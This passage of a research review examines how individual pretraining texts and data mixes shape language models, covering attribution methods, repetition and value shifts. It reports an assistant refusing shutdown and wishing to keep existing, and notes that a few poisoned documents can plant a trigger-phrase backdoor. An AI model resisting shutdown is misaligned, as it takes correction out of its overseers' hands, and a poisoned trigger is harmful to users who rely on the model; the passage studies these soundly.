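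Preference training usually moved these stances less. The preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tended to express the same values, so training the model to favor one over the other did little to change its stance. Still, one method shifted stances on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took clearly different stances, preference training did change the models' stances.

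Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They post-trained base models on reworded versions of some questions and kept others out of training. They varied the share of examples that gave each group's answer to see how closely a model's answers followed that share.

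When most of the post-training examples gave one group's answers, the finished models gave that group's answers even more often than the examples did on the questions the examples covered. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

The training method also determined how much of an earlier leaning survived. Liu and colleagues first gave a Llama model a strong leaning towards one party, then trained it further on an even mix of answers. Another round of supervised finetuning largely removed the leaning, while a common form of preference training left it almost as strong as before. But these leanings came from finetuning, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a developer could remove one acquired in pretraining.

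### Documents about animals, followed by ordinary finetuning

Most assistants get little post-training on how to treat animals, so the selection hypothesis might predict that compassion learned from documents would survive. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 assistant. They trained one version on about 2,500 machine-written documents, such as reports on how attention to animal welfare leads to better results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents never told the reader to care about animals. They then trained both versions on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

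The test had 26 questions on subjects from farming to encounters with unfamiliar species. A language model judged whether each answer showed qualities such as considering the animals' interests and suggesting less harmful options.

| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

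The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to a statistically insignificant difference. The first row isn't a fair comparison of formats, because the documents provided 5.12 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both wrote the documents and graded the test, so it may have favoured answers in a style like its own. In a separate comparison, documents from that model did produce higher scores than documents from two others.

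Oddly, ordinary instructions raised the second version's score by 11 points. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this happened because their animal questions were structured differently from the ordinary ones. Whatever the cause, the test measures more than compassion, so some of the first version's loss may reflect a change in how it writes answers.

Training on animal documents also made models more compassionate towards people than training on documents about urban density did, and this difference remained after ordinary finetuning. In another experiment, reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion for animals, but supervised finetuning greatly reduced it.

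Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that much of the benefit of their documents survived post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added documents to a finished assistant while Tice and colleagues started from base models. But when Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran an experiment on a base model, supervised finetuning still erased much of the gain. The amount of text may matter more than the order. Even Tice and colleagues' smaller set of documents had 500 million tokens, about 100 times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

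### Whether models revert towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why a small amount of later training might wear off. They argue that models are "elastic", and compare datasets to springs joined end to end. A large dataset is a stiff spring and a small one is a loose spring, so when further training pulls on both, the small one gives way more:

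size of dataset A × change on A ≈ size of dataset B × change on B

If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as post-training, the model's ability to predict the post-training text would decline roughly 1,000 times as much under new training as its ability to predict the pretraining text.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during finetuning. They trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers always produced a lower loss than the reverse, although some of the differences were tiny. In another experiment, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but their safety declined faster as they trained on unsafe ones. This effect was stronger in larger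 models and in models with more pretraining.

Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the deterioration alone doesn't show a return to pretraining. The faster decline after more safe training is better evidence, but it could also happen because a model further from the unsafe examples learns more from each of them. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and links reversion particularly to examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would have said.

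The spring formula also assumes the model trained on all the data together. But post-training comes last, and the Hubble experiments showed that models retain late text better than early text. Ji and colleagues say they have not tested their theory across the whole of pretraining and post-training. The theory explains why an assistant's safety training can be fragile, but it can't predict whether a particular idea from pretraining will return.

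### Why the results differ

The two hypotheses fit different traits, and neither fits a whole model as well. Almost any set of example conversations shows an assistant responding to users, so training on it can change when the model gives way to them, even if nobody chose the examples for that purpose. Few preference pairs depend on whether freedom is greater than love, which may be why that difference remains after training on so many of them. Itzhak and colleagues compared models with different bases, while the strongest sycophancy result comes from comparing models with the same base. A shared base can give two models similar tendencies without making them give way on the same questions.

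The effect of a given amount of text depends on the training that follows it. Five million tokens about animals lost most of their measured effect after a few thousand ordinary examples, while preferences from full-scale pretraining partly survived training on 77,000 preference pairs. Yet just 164 examples overrode the charter documents, because they showed the model what to do in exactly the situation the researchers tested. Examples that directly teach a behaviour can outweigh far more text that only makes it likely.

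*Unwitnessed Promises* falls between the extremes. A model that learned in post-training to present both sides of moral disputes would probably do so when asked directly about promises to the dead. A request for a memo about the museum's roof looks less like a moral dispute, so the book's thesis could affect the advice more, provided that pretraining had made the thesis likely.

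## Whether the influence of a single text can be measured

To find out whether pretraining made the thesis of *Unwitnessed Promises* more likely, researchers would have to compare the model with one that trained on the same corpus minus the book. This is a counterfactual question: how would the model's outputs differ if its developers had left this text out? A tester could choose one output, such as a memo telling the museum's trustees that the donor's death changes nothing, and calculate:

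effect of the book = average log-probability with the book − average log-probability without it

The averages are needed because training involves chance. Developers usually start from random weights and shuffle the data, so the same corpus can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore treat influence as a change in the whole range of results that repeated training could produce. They find that some examples drastically change that range without necessarily changing the average.

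### What a direct test costs

The most direct way to measure a text's influence is to retrain the model without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as typically infeasible. Testing 300 great works one at a time would take about 23 years on the processors that pretrained Beam, even with only one run per book.

One training run per book would not be enough. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated a stretch of training with the same starting weights and the same documents in the same order. They attribute this to noise from splitting the work across processors. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares chance variation between runs with the variation that comes from training on different random subsets of the data. The variance from chance was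 0.39 times the variance from switching subsets for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 3.4 times for a small image classifier. Leaving out one text is a much smaller change than switching subsets, so chance could easily hide its effect.

*LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. Averaging over 50 repetitions to reduce the noise took 2,550 training runs of the smallest version of GPT-2. Noise also complicates Meta's claim that a single book makes no meaningful difference to a model's performance, because an effect can be too small to distinguish from chance without being zero.

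### Changing the documents partway through training

Nadkarni and colleagues reduced the computation needed by retraining over only a short stretch of data. They used early copies of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and picked simple facts that a model had just learned. For the capital of France, for example, they replaced the documents in the preceding stretch that mentioned both "France" and "Paris". Across all the facts, they replaced between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of the documents. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell at both model sizes, while accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

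Even so, the models scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact, which changed 17 to 44 per cent of the data. They also tried the reverse, moving relevant documents from a later stretch into an earlier one. The original model had learned all of the chosen facts by the end of the later stretch. With the documents moved, the models learned more of these facts early, but not all of them.

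Exam questions rarely come down to two names, so for these the researchers used BM25, a standard search formula that matches words. They replaced the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question:

| Test | 1 billion weights, original data | 1 billion weights, matches replaced | 7 billion weights, original data | 7 billion weights, matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% |
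| OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

The scores on the original data are high because the researchers chose questions that the models had just learned to answer. All the scores fell, but they stayed well above the baseline of 25 to 28 per cent. The models could have learned some of the answers from documents that came before the edited stretch. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that adding relevant documents doesn't guarantee learning and removing them doesn't always prevent it.

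The effect is consistent, but it was measured immediately after removing large groups of documents. A fully trained model would have had many later chances to learn the same facts, so the lasting effect of one document could be far smaller.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) cut the cost another way, by running ten experiments in a single training run. The researchers trained models with up to 2.7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8 per cent of the data. In one experiment, they put answers to test questions into the corpus. Four repetitions raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. They found negligible interference between the experiments. The same design could test many books at once, but books that argue about the same subject would be more likely to interfere with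 one another.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution methods estimate which training texts contributed to an output, usually without retraining. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, are the best-known example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to language models with as many as 52 billion weights. The calculation has four steps:

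1. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on the text. One more copy of the text would push the weights in the opposite direction.
2. Compute the gradient of the output's log-probability, which shows what changes to the weights would make the output more likely.
3. Correct the push from step 1 for curvature, which measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises as the weights move away from their current values. The correction shrinks the push where the rest of the corpus would resist it and enlarges it where the rest of the corpus hardly matters.
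4. Multiply the corrected push on each weight by that weight's effect on the output, and add up the results.

In symbols:

score = −(gradient of output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of loss on the text)

Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of curvatures. Suppose a model has two weights, and one more copy of a text would push both upwards with a force of 1. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, dividing each push by its curvature gives corrected pushes of 0.1 and 2. If the output's log-probability rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, the score is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 2 = 2.3. Most of the score comes from the second weight, although the output is more sensitive to the first.

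Grosse and colleagues use a scale on which a score of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7. The full Hessian for a model with billions of weights would be far too large to compute, so they approximate it by treating each layer separately and leaving out some kinds of weights.

The method also leaves out much of what happens in training. It estimates the effect of a small change to a finished model, and earlier researchers had found that such estimates often failed to match the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their scores against an easier target, in which they gave a text slightly more weight and trained the finished model further, with a penalty for moving away from its existing weights and predictions. This can't show whether training on *Unwitnessed Promises* early would have changed what the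 model learned from later reviews. The scores also don't cover post-training, because the researchers calculated influence only on pretrained models.

### A science-fiction scene and an answer about shutdown

In the best-known example from this work, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would like to continue existing and learning. For the model with 52 billion weights, the highest-scoring text was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the ship's computer, Hal, tells the departing crew it enjoys working with human beings. Another high-scoring passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts mostly just shared words with the answer, such as a news report saying that a government had no right to "continue existing".

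If the scores are right, a novel affected how a model writes about itself, which is hard to reconcile with Gwern's suspicion that models keep fiction separate. But nobody removed the scene and retrained the model to check. The answer came from a larger, post-trained assistant, while the scores came from smaller pretrained models. Grosse and colleagues say their results concern why a response was available before post-training, and do not explain why the assistant gave it rather than another.

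The scores also suggest that no single text was responsible for an output. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a text with a score of 0.1 would raise the probability of the whole output by only about 11 per cent. No text scored above 1 for any of the eight outputs whose scores the researchers plotted. The researchers conclude that the models learned these outputs from the combined contributions of many texts.

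### Different documents for facts and for methods

How widely influence is spread across training documents depends on the question. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line. Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens.

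A mostly different set of documents influenced the answer to each factual question. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were somewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many mathematical questions of one type, and these documents often demonstrated the method in formulas or code. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

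The researchers checked their method by removing highly ranked documents from a finetuning dataset and retraining a model. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number at random. They didn't run this check for pretraining, and all their reasoning questions were mathematical. If moral reasoning works similarly, the book's influence would be easier to find when someone asks the model what the book's author concluded than when the model writes the museum memo, because the memo could draw on many texts that apply principles to awkward cases.

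### Checking the estimates against retraining

Researchers usually test attribution methods by retraining a model on many subsets of its data. For each subset, they compare the change the method predicted with the change that occurred. The standard score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the method put the changes in the right order and 0 means it did no better than chance. Noise in the retraining lowers this score. By Vary and colleagues' formula, even a perfect method would score only about 0.85 for their GPT-2 models if the model were retrained only once on each subset.

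These tests take a lot of computation, so the models tend to be small. *GRASP* (2026) reports using one with 50 million weights because it had to be retrained for every subset. Results for language models have often been poor. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed badly in most settings, partly because changes in a model's weights don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

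*MAGIC* (2025) describes a more exact method, which traces a text's effect back through every update in a training run. It scored close to 1 in predicting the effect of removing 1 per cent of the data, while older methods often scored below 0.4. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed 20 per cent.

This accuracy didn't extend to a full pretraining run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to all 30,518 updates of one run, the numbers grew too large for the computer to handle. Limiting their growth fixed this, but the method then scored only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 updates in a larger model, it scored 0.86 to 0.99.

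Even when rankings of individual passages were accurate for one training run, they had almost no correlation with the rankings produced after the researchers changed the random seed or the training settings. The patterns for whole types of text did recur. A model solved none of 200 test problems when the researchers removed all the worked examples from part of its training, and 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. A single passage's influence may therefore depend largely on chance details of one run, such as what the model trained on just before it. *f-INE* (2025) reports similar inconsistency in older methods when researchers only reshuffle the data.

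Attribution also gets harder when many texts say the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, finetuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They measured what share of those documents each attribution method found. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent for TRAK, a widely used method, and from 70 to 45 per cent for the method that Grosse and Ruis used. BM25, which only matches words, did well throughout, although the invented facts contained unusually distinctive words.

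Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the standard loss. Its gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once a model predicts a fact with 99 per cent confidence, the words that state the fact have very small gradients, and those from the rest of the document outweigh them. The share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the researchers removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens. Without such a correction, attribution could easily miss a much-discussed book, because the model would already have learned from reviews to predict the book's thesis confidently.

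### Animal advocates' edits to Wikipedia

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) tried to measure the influence of real texts that people had written to inform the public. They studied 125 edits that a volunteer group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, had made to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding sourced material on subjects such as supermarkets' policies on caged hens. They claim that these edits measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. The researchers have ties to animal welfare organisations, and Gnauck belongs to the group that made the edits.

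They first took 36 edited sections and 36 other sections from the same articles. For each of 80 questions about animal welfare, an attribution method called TrackStar ranked all 72 sections by how closely their gradients matched the question's gradient in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The edited sections made up 68 per cent of the top five results, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the questions were about the same companies and people but unrelated to animals, the edited sections made up 52 per cent.

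This shows that the method can match text about animal welfare with questions about animal welfare, but not that the edits changed Llama's answers. The ranking covered only 72 sections, and news reports or campaign websites elsewhere in Llama's training data might have scored much higher. A section on animal welfare written by someone else might also have outranked a section on store locations, and Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such comparison.

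The second test used MAGIC. The researchers finetuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on 118 edited sections and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and repeated this with five different shuffles. The ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were edited sections every time. Each run had only 59 updates of four documents each, which is short enough for MAGIC to work well, and its predictions closely matched the results of retraining. But the random passages had little to do with animals, so they were unlikely to rank highest.

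The third test came closest to measuring a change in the model. The researchers finetuned one copy of the small model on the edited sections and another on the random passages, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal welfare text, the first copy had a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the second and 11.9 for the original model. The abstract describes this text as held out from training, but the methods section describes testing both copies on the two sets of text used to train them. If the methods section is right, some of the improvement is probably memorisation. Either way, lower perplexity doesn't show that the model would answer a shopper's question differently, and the researchers say they didn't measure what a chatbot says in conversation.

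The researchers also argue that the influence is only two to five times weaker in the largest commercial models, but they did not test this. Their calculation compares the sizes of pretraining corpora, although the edits made up half of the documents in their own finetuning runs. At a generous 500 tokens each, the 118 sections would total 59,000 tokens. Even with the nine exposures the researchers assume, they would make up about one part in 28 million of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Nine exposures may also be too many, since Olmo 3's pretraining didn't complete even one pass over its Wikipedia material.

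Brazilek and colleagues also point out that news reports and campaigners' websites repeat what the edits say, and argue that this reinforces the edits. The repetition would make the information more influential, but it would probably reduce the influence of the edits themselves, because a model trained without them could learn the same things elsewhere.

The method used by Nadkarni and colleagues would give a more direct answer. Researchers could train one version of an open model on the articles from before the edits and another on the edited articles, then count how often each mentions animal welfare when asked about the supermarkets.

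### Why a few documents can be enough for a rare phrase

Researchers reported in 2025 that a small, nearly fixed number of documents can train a model to give a narrow response, such as writing gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, however large the rest of the corpus is. This doesn't apply to common topics. A rare phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so almost no other text trains the model to continue it differently. But a question about hens or promises resembles thousands of texts that train the model toward other answers.

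*Unwitnessed Promises* might influence a model more through a newly coined term than through its thesis. A few hundred documents that use the term consistently could be enough to teach a model what usually follows it. But the museum's trustees would ask about a roof and some paintings without using the term, so what the model learned about it might not affect the answer.

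## What happens when books and other prized sources are given more weight

The effect of one book may be too small to measure, but a developer can change the weight given to thousands of books at once and compare the resulting models. Developers mostly choose these weights to raise test scores, and researchers who study repetition mostly measure how well a model predicts new text. Giving a source more weight can improve both measures without making the model's answers agree with anything in the source.

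### Weights chosen by test scores

OpenAI decided how much weight to give each of GPT-3's training sources largely by judgement, while the Olmo 3 developers relied more on small trials. According to *Olmo 3*, they trained about five times as many trial models as there were sources to compare, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens of training data. The mix of sources varied randomly from model to model, around the sources' natural shares of the data.

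The developers measured each model's loss on the correct answers to a set of tasks. For every task, they then fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the mix. Formulas of this type have the general form

predicted loss on task i = g(bᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × wⱼ)

Here *wⱼ* is the weight of source *j*, *aᵢⱼ* is the effect of that source on task *i*, *bᵢ* is a constant for the task, and *g* is a fixed curve. A computer search finds the weights that give the lowest average predicted loss while keeping every source within the limit on repetition. With a limit of seven passes, a library of 1 billion tokens could make up at most 0.12 per cent of a 6-trillion-token run. Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *Olmix* and tested it at full scale for Olmo 3.

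The trials favoured web pages about science, mathematics, technology and software. A model with 1 billion weights did worse on only 13 of 54 tasks when trained on the chosen mix of web pages rather than the natural mix. When the developers switched to tasks that emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering, the method produced mixes that suited those tasks. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up about the same share of the pretraining mix as of the available text.

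A developer who cared about moral influence could add a test of moral judgement to the set. But a model with 30 million weights could not write a useful memo to the museum's trustees, so the trials would have to measure the probability it gives to prepared answers. Text that resembles those answers would then look valuable, even if it did not change what a larger model does.

### Why short trials can recommend too many books

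A short trial also repeats a small source far less than the full run does. At a weight of 1 per cent, a 3-billion-token trial uses 30 million tokens from a 1-billion-token library, or 3 per cent of it. A 6-trillion-token run at the same weight goes through the whole library 60 times.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a small trial run can mislead a developer about how much of a prized source to use. The researchers mixed 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text and looked for the mix that produced the model best at predicting other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, a trial on about a sixteenth of the full run's tokens overestimated the best share of Wikipedia by 85 percentage points. The error fell to 10 points when the researchers also shrank the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth, so that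 the trial repeated it as often as the full run would.

They found a similar improvement with summaries of medical papers. But the correction made the error worse for their smallest model, which had 30 million weights. The Olmo 3 developers used models of that size in their trials, so this correction might not have helped them. Their limit on repetition gives some protection, because it rules out 60 passes over any source, whatever the trial results.

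### Extra weight at the end of training

In a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, a 1-billion-token library makes up 1 per cent of the text after a single pass.

*Does your data spark joy?* reported in 2024 that increasing the share of specialised sources late in training raised a model's scores by up to 6.9 percentage points on MMLU, 8.3 on a test of school mathematics and 6.2 on a programming test. The model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, then rivalled a version of Llama 2 that had trained for twice as long. The researchers tried final phases lasting from 5 to 30 per cent of training, and 10 to 20 per cent gave the best balance between these tests and general language ability.

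Developers who give prized sources more weight still keep a lot of ordinary text in the mix. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, filtered web pages made up about half of every midtraining mix. When the developers lengthened the run, they repeated the smaller sources to keep the proportions roughly constant.

Olmo 3's developers tested candidate sources one at a time. They typically trained a model on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Multiple-choice questions a language model had written from Reddit discussions added about 3 points on MMLU. Questions about Wikipedia passages added nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests. With rewritten mathematics pages, the model scored 27 points higher on school mathematics than it had before the extra training, so some of that gain could have come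 from the web text.

The final midtraining mix in *Olmo 3* lists no plain Wikipedia articles, but questions about Wikipedia passages make up 3 per cent of it, roughly 70 times Wikipedia's share of pretraining. The developers in effect gave a prized source more weight by restating it. The form of restatement mattered, since they rejected another developer's machine-written lists of knowledge after finding that the lists did worse than natural text. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, models also learned less from compact outlines than from varied documents.

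The mix includes no collection of books. Anyone could test one with the same method, but the trial uses 5 billion tokens, or about 38,000 books, so a smaller collection would need a smaller trial or several passes through the text.

### What each repeated pass adds

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion weights made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on new text was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model that made one pass over 178 billion tokens. The researchers fitted a formula for the number of new tokens that would be equally useful:

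equivalent new tokens = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, and *R* is the number of passes after the first. The 15 is an approximate value from their experiments. Early repeats count almost as much as new text, but the total cannot exceed 16 times the original text.

Suppose a developer wants a library of 1 billion tokens, about 7,700 books, to make up 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training run. One per cent is 150 billion tokens, so the model has to go through the library 150 times.

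| Passes over the library | Share of the run | Training tokens used | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 4 | 0.027% | 4 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 16 | 0.11% | 16 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 150 | 1% | 150 billion | 16 billion |

The last 134 passes use 134 billion training tokens but add only as much as about 5.5 billion new tokens would. The formula is only a rough guide here, because Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole training set, not one library within a much larger corpus.

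The formula also leaves out any harm from repetition, because it assumes every extra pass helps at least a little. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a separate penalty for repetition, which rises faster than the number of repeats and also rises as the model gets larger relative to the amount of unique text.

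Four passes is not a fixed limit either. Chai and Xiong looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones. Their results roughly follow this rule:

number of passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens / model weights)^0.24

For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 10 passes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model used to derive the rule had only 361 million weights. Another set of experiments used models of different sizes, all trained on the same 1 billion tokens. Loss on new text was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million weights and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. Training did not need to stop so early for a larger model given more unique text.

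All these figures measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A pass that barely improves those predictions could still improve the model's memory of the library. Based on a rough estimate from Gu and colleagues' biographies, 150 passes would be enough to teach a 70-billion-weight model things that each book mentions only once. A developer who wants the model to remember the books therefore has a reason to keep repeating them well after repetition stops improving the model's general ability.

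### How repetition can harm the rest of the model

Repeating a small source many times can make a model worse at predicting other text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text plus repeated copies of a small sample. In one case, 0.1 per cent of the data was repeated 100 times, so copies made up a tenth of the training text. The model, which had 800 million parameters, predicted new text about as well as one half its size.

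Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny sample a great many times, did little damage. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst cases fall between these extremes because the model can memorise the sample there, but only by using much of its capacity. Repetition especially damaged the model's ability to do simple copying. When copies made up 3 per cent of training, the worst number of repeats reduced a model's effective size by at most 15 per cent on ordinary text, but by up to threefold on a test that repeated a paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times. The researchers warned developers of large models to be careful about overfitting Wikipedia and books.

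Their models all trained on 100 billion tokens, far too many for the smallest and too few for the largest. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with amounts of text suited to each model's size. Copies again made up 10 per cent of training. A model with 344 million weights did worst when it saw the same 4.5 million tokens, roughly the length of 35 books, about 155 times. It then did no better than a model trained on entirely new text with two-thirds as much computation.

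In that result, the worst number of repeats raised loss by only 1 to 4 per cent across all the models. Reducing loss even slightly takes a lot of extra training, which is why the waste looks so large when Chudnovsky and colleagues express it as computation. They based the conversion on a curve fitted to only six training runs, so the two-thirds figure is approximate.

The 150-pass library would be a much smaller share of training than these samples. Chai and Xiong also repeated only part of a training set, and found that the extra loss rose faster than the repeated share. If their fitted rule holds, cutting that share from 10 to 1 per cent with the same number of passes would make the extra loss about 13 times smaller. But they tested at most 32 passes, and all of these experiments used models with far fewer than 70 billion weights.

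The most harmful number of passes could depend heavily on model size. It fell from about 1,400 for Chudnovsky and colleagues' smallest model to 155 for their largest. Extending that trend to a model with 70 billion weights gives less than one pass, which makes no sense as a number of repeats. The researchers accept that their rule cannot make exact predictions for very large models.

A developer can limit the damage from repetition by spacing the repeats out. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of the text several times in a row, loss rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte of text. Changing the order of the portions within each pass changed loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

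Repeating books may also do less harm than repeating some other sources. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven kinds of text. After 16 passes, loss on new code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on new books had not risen. They attribute the difference to code being more predictable. They left out weight decay, a common setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and reduces the damage from repetition, so repetition might do less harm in a production run.

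### Giving weight to similar text

Instead of repeating a small library, a developer could give more weight to web pages that resemble it. Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, sorted a huge collection of web text into about 260,000 clusters of similar passages. They then matched passages from a small specialised collection to the same clusters and calculated:

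importance of a cluster = its share of the specialised text / its share of the web text

A cluster that contains 0.1 per cent of the specialised text but only 0.01 per cent of the web gets ten times its natural weight. The specialised collection had to be only 14 million tokens long, or about 108 books, and the model did not have to train on any of it. With Wikipedia as the specialised collection, perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 11.9 to 10.2 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

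The improvement came with worse results on other subjects. A model trained on web text chosen to resemble medical papers did better than an ordinary model on 97 per cent of the medical text, but worse on 96 per cent of the general web text.

This method avoids the shortage of books. Grangier and colleagues estimate that 100 billion tokens is about a million books, or 60 times as many as the leading English-language publisher releases in a year. At that rate, the publisher would need 90 years to produce enough new books to fill 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training run.

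For *Unwitnessed Promises*, the method would probably favour reviews, ethics lectures and family arguments about wills. If Richmond is right that authors influence models through what other people write, these texts could influence a model more than extra copies of the book would. But the clusters group passages by subject, so they would also include attacks on the book's thesis. The model would get more practice reasoning about promises without necessarily moving towards the author's view.

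### Training with and without a source

Researchers can also judge a source by training a model without it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. One model's corpus included every site, and another's left out those that had opted out by January 2025, which removed 8 per cent of the text. A third model's corpus left out those sites and 1,158 news publishers.

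The average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and language were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 per cent, so the missing text made no visible difference to these scores. On narrower tests, the models without the opted-out sites were worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at recognising claims altered to mislead them. Leaving out major medical publishers also worsened results in biomedicine.

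This is partly because removing a publisher's site does not remove all of its text. When Fan and colleagues left out the sites that had opted out, the share of documents with a long passage in common with the *New York Times* fell by only a quarter, because other sites had republished its articles. Similarly, deleting a book from the corpus will often leave its best-known passages in other documents.

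Book publishers care about these results because they want to be paid. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishing houses demanded compensation from their government if developers trained models on their works. If a book's value is measured by a model's results on general tests, an individual author will have little to claim.

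Meta used such a measure in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that authors brought over the training of its Llama models. The company claimed that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06 per cent. The figure is easy to believe, and if it is right, no single book is necessary for a model's general ability.

A limit of 0.06 per cent per book shows much less about the value of books as a group than about the value of a single book. If each of the 196,000 books in Books3 improved performance by that much and the effects added up, the total improvement would be more than 100 times the original score. That is impossible, so the limit is too loose to show whether the whole collection matters. The limit is also tiny compared with the noise in these tests. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the score on one test rose for no obvious reason from 52.2 to 57.5 per cent when they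 removed the opted-out text.

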